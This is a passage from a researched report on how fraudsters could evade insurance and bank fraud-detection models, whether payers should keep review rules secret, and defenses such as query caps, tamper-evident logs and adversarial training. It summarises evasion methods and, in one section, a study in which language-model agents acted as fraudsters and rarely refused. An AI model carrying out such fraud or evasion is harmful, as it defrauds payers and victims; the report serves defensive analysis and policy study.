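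A provider's billing history also limits evasion, because fraud-scoring models often use it to score new claims and the provider cannot simply rewrite it when filing a claim. For example, if a practice has billed 1,000 visits, 400 of them at level 5, adding 100 visits at lower levels to look more normal reduces the level 5 share only from 40 to about 36 percent.

Research on bank fraud has dealt with this problem more fully. Banks compare each transfer with the customer's past behavior, using figures such as the number of transfers that day and the average amount that month. An attack designed for images might lower the average but leave the total and the count unchanged, which is arithmetically impossible. A thief can submit only ordinary transfers, and the bank's software calculates these figures from them.

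Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, designed attacks that respected this. They used more than a million real transfers by customers of one banking group, from 2012 to 2013 and from 2014 to 2015. Since they had no confirmed frauds, they added frauds invented with advice from the bank's experts. Their six detectors included Banksealer, a system the bank used.

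The simulated thief controlled the amount and timing of each transfer. For each victim, the thief planned either 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. A surrogate model predicted which planned transfers would pass the fraud detector, and the thief made only those. Every altered input was therefore a transfer that someone could have made.

The experiment gave the thief four levels of access. Even at the lowest, the thief had the bank's older transactions and a month of the victim's history, which a real thief might have to obtain with malware. At that level, 54 to 100 percent of the attempted transfers got past the detectors. Having the detector's training data, or knowing how it summarized each customer's history, made little consistent difference. When the thief had full knowledge of the detector, every attempted transfer got past it.

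A dishonest provider would have an advantage over this thief because it already has its own billing history. But it would not see the claims from other providers that the payer can compare with the ones it submits. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers used data from a large Italian bank to show that frauds could escape detection by imitating normal behavior (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, 2018). Such imitation would be harder for a provider that could not see what the payer considers normal.

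### Slow and uncertain feedback

Most attacks on image classifiers assume the attacker can try again immediately. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, explain why this assumption is unrealistic for stolen cards. With each trial payment, the thief risks losing a card they had to buy or steal. Even if the payment is accepted, an investigator may review it later and block the card. By the time the thief has learned what works, the bank may have updated its model.

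Insurance has similar delays, because an audit or fraud investigation may come years after a claim is paid. Until then, a false claim that was paid is labeled honest in the payer's data, and a detector trained on that data may learn to accept similar claims. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues study poisoning attacks, in which an attacker deliberately causes a detector to learn such errors.

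Evading detection is in some ways easier for a fraudulent biller than for a card thief. A provider can often resubmit a refused claim, using the remittance notice as a guide, while a card thief may lose the card after a refused payment and learn only that the payment failed.

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that learns from each attempt. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward, in this case an accepted payment. The program had no training data, and its only feedback was whether each payment was accepted. It could choose some fields, such as the amount, but others were fixed or hidden from it.

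The detectors were a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. On simulated card payments, the random forest caught 82 percent of ordinary fraud and the neural network caught 81 percent. But when the attacking program could not see or change the customer's or the merchant terminal's history, it got 28 percent of 4,000 payments past the random forest and 97 percent past the neural network. A payer that compared the detectors only on past fraud would have missed this difference.

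The program also needed many attempts to learn. When it could set every field, it got only 15 percent of its first 300 payments past the random forest, but 75 percent of the first 4,000. A medical practice that files 5,000 claims a year would need more than nine months to make 4,000 attempts, even if it used every claim as a test. A large billing company could make that many attempts much sooner, but a program that failed most of its first few hundred would give plenty of warning to a payer that was watching for such failures.

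The attack did better on a dataset of real European card payments, usually passing in about 90 percent or more of 4,000 attempts. But most fields in that dataset are mathematical mixtures of the original details, so the program was choosing values that no cardholder could enter. Lunghi and colleagues say their attack is not an immediate threat to any real system. It does not yet handle delays caused by human investigators, limits on how often someone can use a card, or fields with fixed categories, which include nearly every important field in a medical claim.

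### Language-model agents

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) tested 16 language models as fraudsters on a simulated social platform. More capable models were generally better at fraud, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two of the stronger ones, succeeded in 60 to 64 percent of conversations. The model that refused most often did so only 0.3 percent of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since. But these agents had to win a victim's trust and persuade them to transfer money, which is very different from getting a claim past a detector.

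*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) is closer to the subject. It examines how well agents can assess clinical models for weaknesses, including vulnerability to evasion. It mentions a fraudulent claim that a model wrongly scores as low risk, but only as an example of why someone would want to attack such models.

Agents that write software could make attacks like those described above cheaper to build, but this may not help a fraudster much, because the programming was never the hardest part. Amerirad and colleagues built their mammogram attack themselves and thought that such attacks could be quite inexpensive. A fraudster would still need a payer's past decisions or a way to test many claims, and an agent cannot supply either by writing better code. An agent might learn more from a payer's decisions on a few claims because it could also read the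 payer's published rules, but these studies do not test that.

### How far laboratory rates carry over

Only one of these experiments included a test on a system in live use. Cartella and colleagues used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a production system whose purpose they kept confidential. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without human review, a success rate of 13.6 percent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 27 percent, but it is clearly far below the 100 percent that the same methods achieved on the loan data.

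Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the surrogate and the real system. Carminati and colleagues found a similar drop in a separate test of attacks designed for images. Their best attack fooled the neural network it was designed for 99.3 percent of the time. Only 16.1 percent of the same altered inputs got past a random forest trained on the same data, and some of those may not have represented possible bank transfers. A hospital's denial-prediction model could differ even more from a payer's fraud-scoring model, because the two learn from different labels.

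Cartella and colleagues expect that they could raise their live success rate above 13.6 percent by making the altered transactions look safer to the surrogate before submitting them. A payer could respond by training its detector on altered examples.

A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much fraud the detector missed before the attack. The bank experiment is unusual in allowing readers to compare the two. The table shows results for an attacker with the lowest level of access, and each range covers the three plans for splitting up the theft.

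| Detector | Ordinary invented frauds missed | Attempted frauds missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% |
| Active learning, which uses analysts' feedback | 10.3% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75–95% |

Banksealer missed up to 95 percent of frauds under attack, but it had already missed 88.5 percent of ordinary frauds. The researchers kept the bank analysts' settings for Banksealer but tuned the other detectors to the data. The random forest had the lowest miss rate under two of the three plans, yet the attack raised its miss rate by more than 55 percentage points. The ordinary frauds and the attack frauds were not identical sets, so the comparison is approximate.

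Counting transfers separately can also make an attack look safer for the thief than it is. When the thief planned 20 transfers per victim, 63 percent of attempted transfers got past the random forest, but it caught at least one transfer for 93 percent of victims. Someone who bills for false care faces the same problem. If each false claim had a 99 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of getting 100 through without a flag would be 37 percent, and for 500 it would be below 1 percent. Whether this matters depends on what the payer does after a flag. Sparrow described payers that refused one claim after another from the same source without becoming suspicious.

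An attacker can also raise the success rate by attempting fewer frauds, without necessarily stealing more. The thief who had full knowledge of the random forest and planned five large transfers per victim was never caught, but attempted only about a third of them and stole €7.7 million. The thief with the least knowledge attempted about 70 percent of the planned transfers, had 62 percent of those accepted and stole €8.1 million. *FRAUDability* (2023), a study of how vulnerable individual bank customers are to fraud, accordingly measures the money stolen and the time before detection as well as the share of frauds that pass.

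For insurance claims, the evasion rates near 100 percent are best read as what is possible with unlimited queries or a nearly exact copy of the detector. Someone using a rough surrogate would probably do much worse, perhaps closer to the 14 to 16 percent in the two transfer tests, although neither test used medical claims. Human review could lower the rate further for the few claims that get it.

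Even a low success rate can help a fraudster, because most of these experiments start with frauds that the detector has already caught, and other false claims pass without any tuning. If a payer's software stopped 20 percent of a scheme's false claims and tuning got 14 percent of those through, the share paid would rise only from 80 to about 83 percent. If the software stopped 90 percent, the same tuning would more than double the share paid, from 10 to about 23 percent.

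## Keeping review rules secret, and the duty to explain a denial

In several of the evasion experiments, attackers with full knowledge of a detector got every altered input past it. Payers could defend against this by telling billers less about how they check claims, but honest providers and patients need much of the same information to correct or contest a denial. Medicare has tried both secrecy and publication with one kind of rule, the medically unlikely edit (MUE), which limits how many units of a service can be billed for one patient in one day.

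### Medicare's hidden limits

The first MUEs took effect on January 1, 2007, and for almost two years all of them were secret. In September 2008, CMS was still telling providers that the limits were "for CMS and CMS Contractors' use only". Providers could ask about the reasoning behind a limit but could not find out the limit itself.

Later that month, CMS (2008) announced in a letter to providers that from October 1 it would publish most of the limits, mainly those of one, two or three units. CMS kept many limits of four or more secret, along with a few lower ones, because it was concerned about fraud and abuse. It did not explain in the letter why higher limits were riskier, but a plausible reason is that they leave more room for padding. A limit of one on removing an appendix tells a biller nothing useful, but a limit of 12 on a drug that patients usually receive in 4 units shows how far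 the biller could inflate the dose.

CMS also warned that a published limit was not an allowance, and that providers who billed below it could still face medical review. The unpublished limits were not completely secret. National health care organizations had reviewed the early MUEs before they took effect, and CMS asked those that knew unpublished limits to keep them confidential.

### What GAO found in 2013

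By January 2013, CMS had 20,750 published and 4,150 unpublished limits, according to GAO's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2013). The unpublished limits covered services and items with a history of fraudulent or abusive billing, including some drugs and medical equipment. CMS kept them secret to deter providers from billing up to the maximum.

GAO examined Medicare's 2011 payments for 1,845 types of services with hidden limits, which totaled $23.9 billion. About $14 million of that, less than 0.1 percent, was for quantities above the limit with nothing on the claim to explain the extra units. The software missed them because it checked each line of a claim separately and did not add up the day's total.

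The low figure doesn't show that secrecy worked, because GAO counted payments above the limits, while CMS was trying to deter billing up to them. A supplier who guessed that a limit was 10 and billed exactly 10 units for every patient would have counted as within the limit. CMS's contractor had also set the limits high to avoid refusing necessary care, so most honest claims would have fallen below them even if the limits had been public. And since the software refused any single line that exceeded its limit, the payment data left out those attempts.

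A researcher could test deterrence by checking whether billing began to cluster just below the limits that CMS published in October 2008, but not below those it kept hidden. GAO did not do this. It had earlier found about $8.6 million in payments above the published limits in fiscal year 2010, compared with $14 million above the hidden ones. That difference does not show that secrecy failed, because CMS had chosen to hide the limits for services with a record of abuse.

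The study better supports watching which providers exceed the limits. One hundred providers received nearly 44 percent of the excess payments but only about 1 percent of all payments for these services. GAO gave the contractors it interviewed the names of 10 providers in each of their areas who had received at least $3,000 above the limits. Only one contractor was already reviewing a provider on its list, after a fraud referral about something else. Some of the extra units may have been necessary, so the excess does not prove fraud, but it gave the contractors a short list of providers to check.

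Hidden limits also got less outside scrutiny. CMS sent proposed limits to medical societies for comment, but not the ones it planned to keep secret. Some contractors had set stricter limits of their own, and GAO estimated that applying these nationally to 13 services would have saved another $7.8 million. CMS had not asked the contractors for their limits. GAO recommended that CMS examine them, and now lists that recommendation as implemented.

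### The present policy

CMS still publishes most limits and keeps the rest confidential. Its *Medicare NCCI Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs)* page, last modified in May 2026, calls the confidential values "not releasable" and adds that a limit's status as published or confidential can change.

A provider who exceeds a hidden limit still receives a reason for the denial. Under CMS's *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04* (2026), in effect since July, contractors must deny the whole claim line and send reason code 151, meaning the claim does not support that many units. The provider can appeal, and for many services the contractor may then pay for units above the limit if the provider coded them correctly and the patient needed them. Other limits are absolute because exceeding them would contradict the code itself. For example, a patient cannot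 have two "initial days" on a ventilator on the same date.

The contractor's decision on the appeal must explain the edit in more detail. The provider cannot bill the patient for the refused units, so this kind of secrecy harms patients less than a hidden coverage rule would.

Anyone can ask CMS to reconsider a limit, according to CMS's *Introduction for Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Policy Manual* (2026). The request should suggest a different value, which is difficult without knowing the current one.

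Medicare's contractors have secret limits of their own. CGS Medicare's *Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs) & Clinically Unbelievable Edits (CUEs)* (2021) describes limits on medical supplies, all of them confidential. Patients often exceed the normal quantities because several suppliers serve them at once. An honest supplier could therefore run into a secret limit because of sales it does not know about, though it can appeal with medical records.

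Each quarter, CMS publishes what it calls the "complete" files in *Medicaid NCCI Edit Files*. If these include limits for services whose Medicare limits are hidden, researchers could compare billing in the two programs, although differences in patients and prices would complicate the comparison.

### The case for concealment

Sparrow argued that payers should be less predictable because fraudsters, unlike workplace hazards, look for new methods when old ones are blocked. Sparrow advised insurers to conceal some of their detection methods, keep changing their thresholds and the areas they examine, and add some randomness, so that fraudsters could not work out the system.

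The case of the hospice owner accused of buying dead people's identities gives this advice some support, because figures are harder to manipulate without knowing which ones investigators watch. But Sparrow based the advice on experience with fraud control, not on a test comparing secretive payers with open ones.

How much secrecy harms honest providers depends on what the payer hides. They can bill correctly without knowing which patterns trigger a fraud investigation, but they need to know what the payer covers. Changing the threshold for automatic denials can also be unfair, because two identical claims may be decided differently for no reason that either provider could discover.

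A payer can use randomness without keeping its rules secret. If it announces that it will thoroughly check 2 percent of claims chosen at random, a dishonest biller still cannot tell which ones. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show mathematically that randomness can make decisions more accurate when people alter their applications to suit the rule. It makes more sense for a payer to randomize audits than denials, because an honest provider can pass an audit but cannot correct a random denial.

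### What providers and patients are entitled to know

A clerk cannot fix a missing authorization without knowing it is missing, and a patient cannot argue that a treatment was necessary without knowing that the insurer considered it unnecessary. Hidden rules are also harder to correct. When CMS checked its MUEs against six months of claims from 2006, it raised some and lowered others. While the limits were secret, a doctor could appeal a denial but could not point out that the limit was too low.

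US law mostly requires payers to explain individual denials rather than publish all their rules. For private employers' health plans, the main federal law is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which requires a "full and fair" review of claims. Labor Department rules under ERISA require a plan to give the specific reasons for a denial. If the plan relied on an internal rule or guideline, it must include that rule or guideline in the denial notice or offer a free copy on request.

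KFF reports that the Affordable Care Act based protections across private insurance on ERISA's rules and let patients appeal to an independent reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, a professional must review denials based on medical necessity, and an insurer cannot decide necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. In Medicaid managed care, a person with suitable expertise must make any decision to deny a service, although the rules do not mention AI.

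State laws differ in what they require. Besides Illinois's rule on human reviewers, KFF gives these examples:

| State | What the law requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Alabama | AI used for prior authorization must take account of the patient's history and circumstances |
| California | Insurers must periodically assess and revise their AI tools for accuracy |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner can inspect an automated decision system at any time |
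| Utah | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to the public, the regulator, providers in their network and members |

A dishonest biller could not use any of these laws to get the formula behind a fraud score. Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI but not how it works, and Texas lets a regulator inspect the system without making it public. A payer can therefore be accountable for its model without showing it to everyone who submits claims. ERISA's duty to supply an internal rule goes further, but it covers the rule behind a particular denial, not every signal that might start an investigation.

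These protections have large gaps. Most of the state laws cover decisions about medical necessity and may not apply when an insurer refuses a claim for an administrative reason, such as an exclusion in the plan. Most workers insured through their jobs are in plans that the employer funds itself, and ERISA would probably override state AI laws for those plans. No federal guidance explains what "full and fair" review means when an insurer uses AI. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers cumbersome.

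A right to individual review is also hard to enforce when patients cannot see how the insurer decides. KFF describes a Labor Department case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without assessing whether each patient needed the care. Each patient would have seen only their own denial, which could look like an ordinary decision. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund for patients.

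### When people change their answers to suit the rule

Researchers in a field called strategic classification study what happens when people know they are being judged and adjust to the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between two players. The first, called the Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second, the Contestant, can then change some personal details at a cost. If x is the Contestant's true description and y is the altered one, the Contestant chooses y to maximize:

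payoff = f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected person makes the change only if it costs less than 2. In money terms, a biller alters a claim when the extra payment exceeds the cost of altering it, including any expected penalty.

The Jury can plan for this. Suppose applicants with a true score of 50 or more deserve a loan, and anyone can add up to 10 points through tricks that cost less than the loan is worth. A published cutoff of 50 would let in everyone with a true score of 40 or more. A cutoff of 60 would be more accurate, because only applicants with a true score of 50 or more could reach it. But deserving applicants with true scores below 60 would have to use the tricks to get a loan.

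Hardt and colleagues tested this approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming. They argued that secrecy was "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. But they accepted that analysis might show secrecy to be necessary in some cases.

This theory assumes that cheating is meaningfully difficult. If a biller can enter a false diagnosis as easily as a true one, no cutoff based on the diagnosis can separate the two. A payer would have to ask for something harder to fake.

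### How hiding the rule can make decisions worse

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if the Jury sets a strict rule, like the cutoff of 60, but keeps it secret. People then have to guess the rule from other people's results. An applicant with a true score of 55 who thinks the cutoff is 58 will raise their score only to 58 and be rejected, despite deserving the loan. Because people change no more than they think they need to, even a small underestimate can leave many of them just short of the cutoff.

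Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the error rate under a hidden rule minus the error rate under the same rule when everyone knows it. Hiding a rule can cause new mistakes, but it can also correct some of the open rule's mistakes. Suppose the open rule is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and hiding it changes the outcome in 12 percent. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the price of opacity is at least 2 percentage points. In general, secrecy raises the error rate if the share of outcomes it changes is more than twice the open rule's error rate.

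In a simulation where people's scores followed a bell curve, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few past decisions. The increase leveled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100. By then their guesses about the rule were almost right, but many still stopped on the wrong side of it.

The researchers also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, and simulated how applicants would change their details. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the secret rule wrongly rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the open rule would have accepted. Applicants with few connections on the site had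 fewer decisions to learn from. One applicant would have qualified with their true details, but changed them after seeing mostly rejections and was turned down.

Secrecy can also help, as it did in another of the paper's simulations. The harmful result depends on the Jury assuming that people know the rule and therefore demanding more of them. If the Jury could predict how people would respond to a hidden rule, it could choose a better one.

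Most honest providers stay below an MUE without changing anything, because the limits are high. Secrecy mainly affects providers with unusual patients. They can sometimes add a modifier to explain the extra units, but CMS officials told GAO that providers may leave it out because they do not know the service has a limit. These providers resemble the qualified loan applicants who would have taken the right step if they had known about it. The theory is therefore a good reason to worry about hidden payment rules, but a weaker objection to hidden fraud scores, as long as a high score leads to an investigation and not an automatic denial.

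### Revealing part of a rule

A payer can disclose part of its review rules and keep the rest secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a decision-maker who can truthfully narrow down the possible rules without revealing the exact one. For example, a lender could say which details matter but not how much weight each one has. The paper finds that partial disclosure can lead to more accurate decisions than full disclosure, because it may help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to make cheating worthwhile.

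An invented example shows how this could work for claims. Suppose a payer will pay $100 if a claim includes a particular record, and providers know only that it is one of four equally likely records. An honest clinic spends $30 in staff time to find and send each record. A dishonest clinic has to forge the records, which costs $60 each. The table shows each clinic's most profitable choice and what it would earn on average.

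| What the payer reveals | Honest clinic | Forger, $60 a record | Forger, $10 a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Sends nothing | Sends nothing | Sends all four, earns $60 |
| It is one of two named records | Sends both, earns $40 | Sends nothing | Sends both, earns $80 |
| The exact record | Sends it, earns $70 | Sends it, earns $40 | Sends it, earns $90 |

When forging a record costs $60, partial disclosure works best, because only the honest clinic finds it worthwhile to send the records. When forgery costs $10, no level of disclosure keeps the forger out, and complete secrecy is the worst choice because the forger sends all four records while the honest clinic gives up. Chatbots that write convincing notes may be making forgery cheaper for some kinds of claims. Secrecy would then do more harm to honest providers unless the payer asked for evidence that was still expensive to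 fake.

Finding the best amount to reveal can also be difficult. Cohen and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. They give efficient solutions for simpler cases, in which people consider all possible rules equally likely. A payer would also need to know what providers already believe about its rules, and an experienced billing company may know much more than a small practice.

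Some forms of partial disclosure are already common. A payer that gives a reason without a score tells the provider what was wrong but not how close the claim came to approval. An honest clerk who learns that authorization is missing can add it without knowing the score. The score would be more useful to a dishonest biller, as the invented scan claim showed. Withholding scores therefore does little harm to honest providers if the reasons are specific enough to act on.

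Hiding only a threshold does more harm. After a denial with code 151, the provider knows that the quantity was the problem and can appeal with records, but it could not have known beforehand that the claim needed more explanation. CMS could reduce this problem by naming every service that has a limit while keeping some of the numbers secret. Honest providers would then know when to explain a large quantity. But a large billing company could still work out many of the numbers from its clients' denials. Ghalme and colleagues mention a similar project in Germany that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

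A payer could also publish its rules only after replacing them, so that outsiders could check old rules for mistakes without seeing the current ones. But Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) found in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that such a policy can backfire. In their model, people see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, with recent rules counting more. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly they forget old rules.

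In the worst case, a decision-maker that keeps its rule secret makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with an open rule, or about 10 times as many if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different original descriptions that people could alter to look the same. One reason for the extra mistakes is that people who are guessing at the current rule may change their details even when no change would get them accepted, whereas people who know the rule would leave them alone. This gives the decision-maker less reliable information for improving the rule.

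These are worst-case results, and real billers are not trying to cause as many mistakes as possible. The model also assumes that the decision-maker learns the right answer after every decision, but a payer may never find out that a claim was false. The results still suggest a risk in Sparrow's advice to keep changing thresholds. If a payer changes them faster than honest providers can learn them, some of those providers will prepare their claims for a rule that no longer applies.

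Delayed publication would also do little to help a patient who has just received a denial, because the deadline for an appeal could pass before the insurer released the rule. The patient would still need a reason at the time of the decision.

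## Controlling access to claims-review models and recording their use

Even if a payer keeps its rules secret, a biller can test claims on a denial-prediction model the provider already has. Vendors and hospitals could limit who uses these models and record what users do with them, and payers could make their own models harder to fool. Some of the proposed measures come from general machine-learning security, where much of the research concerns image classifiers, and others come from people who work on medical records and billing.

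| Measure | Origin | Whom it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verified users and limited roles | General computer security, since proposed for claims systems | Outsiders, and employees acting alone |
| Query caps, detection of probing, withheld scores | General machine-learning security | Billers who test many versions of a claim |
| Link to the signed medical record | Medical records and billing | Billers who choose a code the record does not support |
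| Log of changes | Medical records and billing | Billers who alter a claim or record afterward |
| Scheduled retraining and independent model audits | Proposed for health claims | Fraudsters who reuse a method that once worked |
| Adversarial training | General machine-learning security | Attackers who make small changes to an input |
| Sensitivity audits | Public-policy modeling, since proposed for insurers | Nobody directly, but they find weak points |

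### Who can use a model, and how often

The simplest control is to give accounts only to identified people who work for a provider, and to require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Amador Medina and colleagues propose multi-factor access for claims-analysis platforms, along with regular attempts by testers to break in. The login step costs little and would keep out someone who had only a stolen password. But a dishonest coder at a real hospital would already have an account, and a sham clinic could get one unless the vendor checked that it treats patients.

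Role limits restrict what each account can do. For example, a coder could run predictions only on assigned claims, while a compliance officer could read everything but not change it. These limits restrain an employee acting alone, but not the hospital's managers, who decide which roles people get.

A cap on queries limits how many predictions a user can request, so that a program cannot keep searching for an input the model will accept. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent attacks can fool a classifier without access to its internals, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An annual cap below 1,000 would be too low for an honest practice that checks 5,000 claims a year. A cap of five predictions per claim would be more practical and would stop a long automated search on any one claim. But a false claim may need only one new code to be accepted, as in the invented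 scan claim, and an experienced biller might guess it within five tries.

Vendors could also look for users who probe the model. The software would group predictions that share a patient, a date and a procedure, then count the different diagnoses the user had tried. A clerk fixing a mistake might try two, but someone who tries a dozen, none of them in the patient's record, is probably searching for one the insurer will pay for. An alert should lead to a check of the record, not a locked account, because a complicated case can also take several drafts. Payers already hold the data to run the same count on claims that providers resubmit after a denial.

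Nobody appears to have tested this on insurance claims. NIST discusses limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as defenses against people trying to copy a model, but warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around them. A biller could, for instance, spread the tests across several accounts. Recognizing a single altered input is even harder, and NIST cites researchers who defeated 10 methods for doing so, but a vendor can examine the whole sequence of drafts.

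Withholding exact scores, as payers commonly do, would make it harder to search for fraudulent claims that the model would pass, but some attacks need only the model's final decision. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested one such attack on an XGBoost model trained to find card fraud. It cut the model's precision-recall area to 0.002, about what a random ordering would score on data in which 0.17 percent of payments were fraudulent. A thief could not have carried out this attack, because cardholders cannot enter most of the dataset's anonymized fields. The result still suggests that hiding scores is weak protection by itself. Clerks would also lose a convenient way to decide which claims to check first.

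### Tying each code to the signed record

In 2006, ONC, the federal office that coordinates health information technology, hired the research institute RTI to recommend protections against fraud in electronic medical records. HHS OIG's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) lists RTI's 14 recommendations. Two are directly relevant to coding tools. The software should link each claim to the medical record behind it, and it should not prompt anyone to add documentation, although it may warn that the documentation does not match the code. Federal certification rules for record systems did not specifically require either.

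In a claims-review tool, the link could begin when the doctor signs the note and the system stores that version with a timestamp. The tool could then suggest a diagnosis only if it pointed to a supporting passage in the signed note. A coder would read the passage before accepting the code. If the doctor later corrected the note, the system would keep the original and save the correction as a separate amendment.

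A biller could then no longer try diagnoses until one lowered the predicted risk of denial, unless the record supported that diagnosis. A doctor who signs a false note could still defeat the check. The link would also delay some bills, because the tool could not suggest a code until the doctor had signed the note. A small practice whose billing company uses separate software would have to connect the two systems or look up passages in the record by hand.

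The inspector general addressed prompts again in February 2026, in compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance is voluntary and nonbinding. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the guidance's examples of potentially abusive practices include failing to delete unsupported diagnoses and using AI-generated prompts that encourage unsupported coding.

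A tool that searches only for missing codes leaves mistaken ones in place. Medicare Advantage insurers can review patients' charts after a visit, and HHS OIG defines these chart reviews as a way both to add missed diagnoses and to delete wrong ones. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *OIG*, 99 percent of the reviews added diagnoses. This suggests that insurers were not looking equally hard for both kinds of error, although many of the additions may have been accurate, since doctors do leave things out. A vendor could make its tool search for both missing and mistaken codes and report a count of each.

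### One change in two logs

A log can preserve evidence that the model was never given, such as how the two clinics that made the same change to the hypothetical scan claim differed. In this example, the scan is of a knee and each clinic's tool logs the change.

| Log entry | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's signed note, March 3 | Describes a ligament injury | Describes knee pain and a normal examination |
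| Original claim, March 5 | Knee pain | Knee pain |
| Model's output, March 5 | 0.73, check the diagnosis | 0.73, check the diagnosis |
| Diagnoses the user tried | One | Six |
| Final change | Ligament injury | Ligament injury |
| Justification | Passage in the March 3 note | Amendment of March 6 that adds a ligament injury |

The first clinic made an honest correction, because its doctor had recorded the injury two days before anyone ran the model. At the second clinic, the only support for the new code appeared the day after the warning and conflicts with the original examination, so the change is unsupported unless the doctor can explain it. A late amendment does not prove fraud, since a doctor may remember a finding after signing. An auditor would therefore also check how often the clinic amends records after a predicted denial, because one such amendment would mean little but 40 in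 a month would be hard to explain.

The log shows when people wrote each entry, but not whether the entry was true. If the second doctor had put the false injury in the original note, the log could have looked just like the first clinic's.

The log must also be protected against tampering. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The log's owner could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so an outsider needs to keep a dated copy of the latest hash, which they can do without seeing any patient data.

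### Logs that hospitals could delete

Hospitals' experience with logs of changes to medical records is discouraging. HHS OIG surveyed 864 hospitals in late 2012 and early 2013, and 95 percent replied. Almost all said that their logs ran at all times, but 44 percent could delete them, 33 percent could turn them off and 11 percent could edit them. Only 61 percent had logs that recorded when someone turned them off, and 44 percent had logs that recorded whether a user had typed, dictated or pasted an entry. Hospitals said they restricted the power to delete or disable logs to people such as system administrators, but those administrators work for the hospital, which profits from its claims.

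The survey is old, and certification rules that applied from October 2013 required logs that users could not alter or delete, though authorized users could still turn the logs off. HHS OIG recommended that logs run whenever the record system is in use. ONC agreed but said it had no legal authority over how providers use the software after certification.

The eight hospitals that HHS OIG visited used their logs to protect privacy, for example by finding staff who had looked up a celebrity's record, but none used them to look for fraud. Payers could not easily check the logs for fraud themselves, because 96 percent of hospitals kept them closed to outsiders. In a companion report, HHS OIG suggested that CMS direct its contractors to use providers' logs. CMS only partly agreed, according to Health Data Management's *HHS Inspector General Faults Steps to Protect EHRs from Enabling Fraud*, and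 few contractors were reviewing electronic records any differently from paper ones.

Logs can help investigators judge whether a record is authentic, as HHS OIG staff explained in an interview. In the Minnesota cases, the defendants created false records after someone asked for evidence. A reliable log would have shown when each one was created. But a fraudster can avoid medical-record software and send typed pages. A payer could treat a missing log as a reason to look more closely, though this would cause extra trouble for honest practices that still use paper.

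Software vendors could keep the logs instead of hospitals, though they depend on the hospitals' business. Insurers with full access could search every draft and rejected suggestion for reasons to deny payment, and an honest hospital might then stop using the tool to find its own errors. A sensible compromise would be for the vendor to store the log, the payer to hold the hashes and an independent auditor to open only the entries for claims under review. RTI recommended a read-only account for auditors, which would suit this arrangement. The log could also help honest hospitals show that they had checked the software's suggestions and had not acted recklessly.

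### Making fraud-scoring models harder to fool

Changing the model itself is mainly useful for payers' fraud-scoring models. Fraudsters adapt to a model that doesn't change, so Amador Medina and colleagues recommend scheduled retraining, periodic independent audits and human review whenever the model's confidence is low. They did not test these proposals.

If a payer misses a false claim and pays it, retraining the model does not correct that claim's label. NIST describes ways to remove corrupted training data by looking for examples that differ from the rest, but these would miss a well-tuned false claim because it would look ordinary. Random audits would supply better labels, although only a few of the audited claims would be fraudulent.

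In adversarial training, developers alter inputs to fool their own model, label those inputs correctly and add them to the training data. NIST counts this among the few defenses that have held up against strong attacks, but says it is expensive and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets to test adversarial training on a neural network. They also tested a simple form of input checking that replaced extreme numbers with more typical ones. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. In every dataset except the anonymized card payments, the attacker had to produce valid records and could change only fields that a real borrower or fraudster might control.

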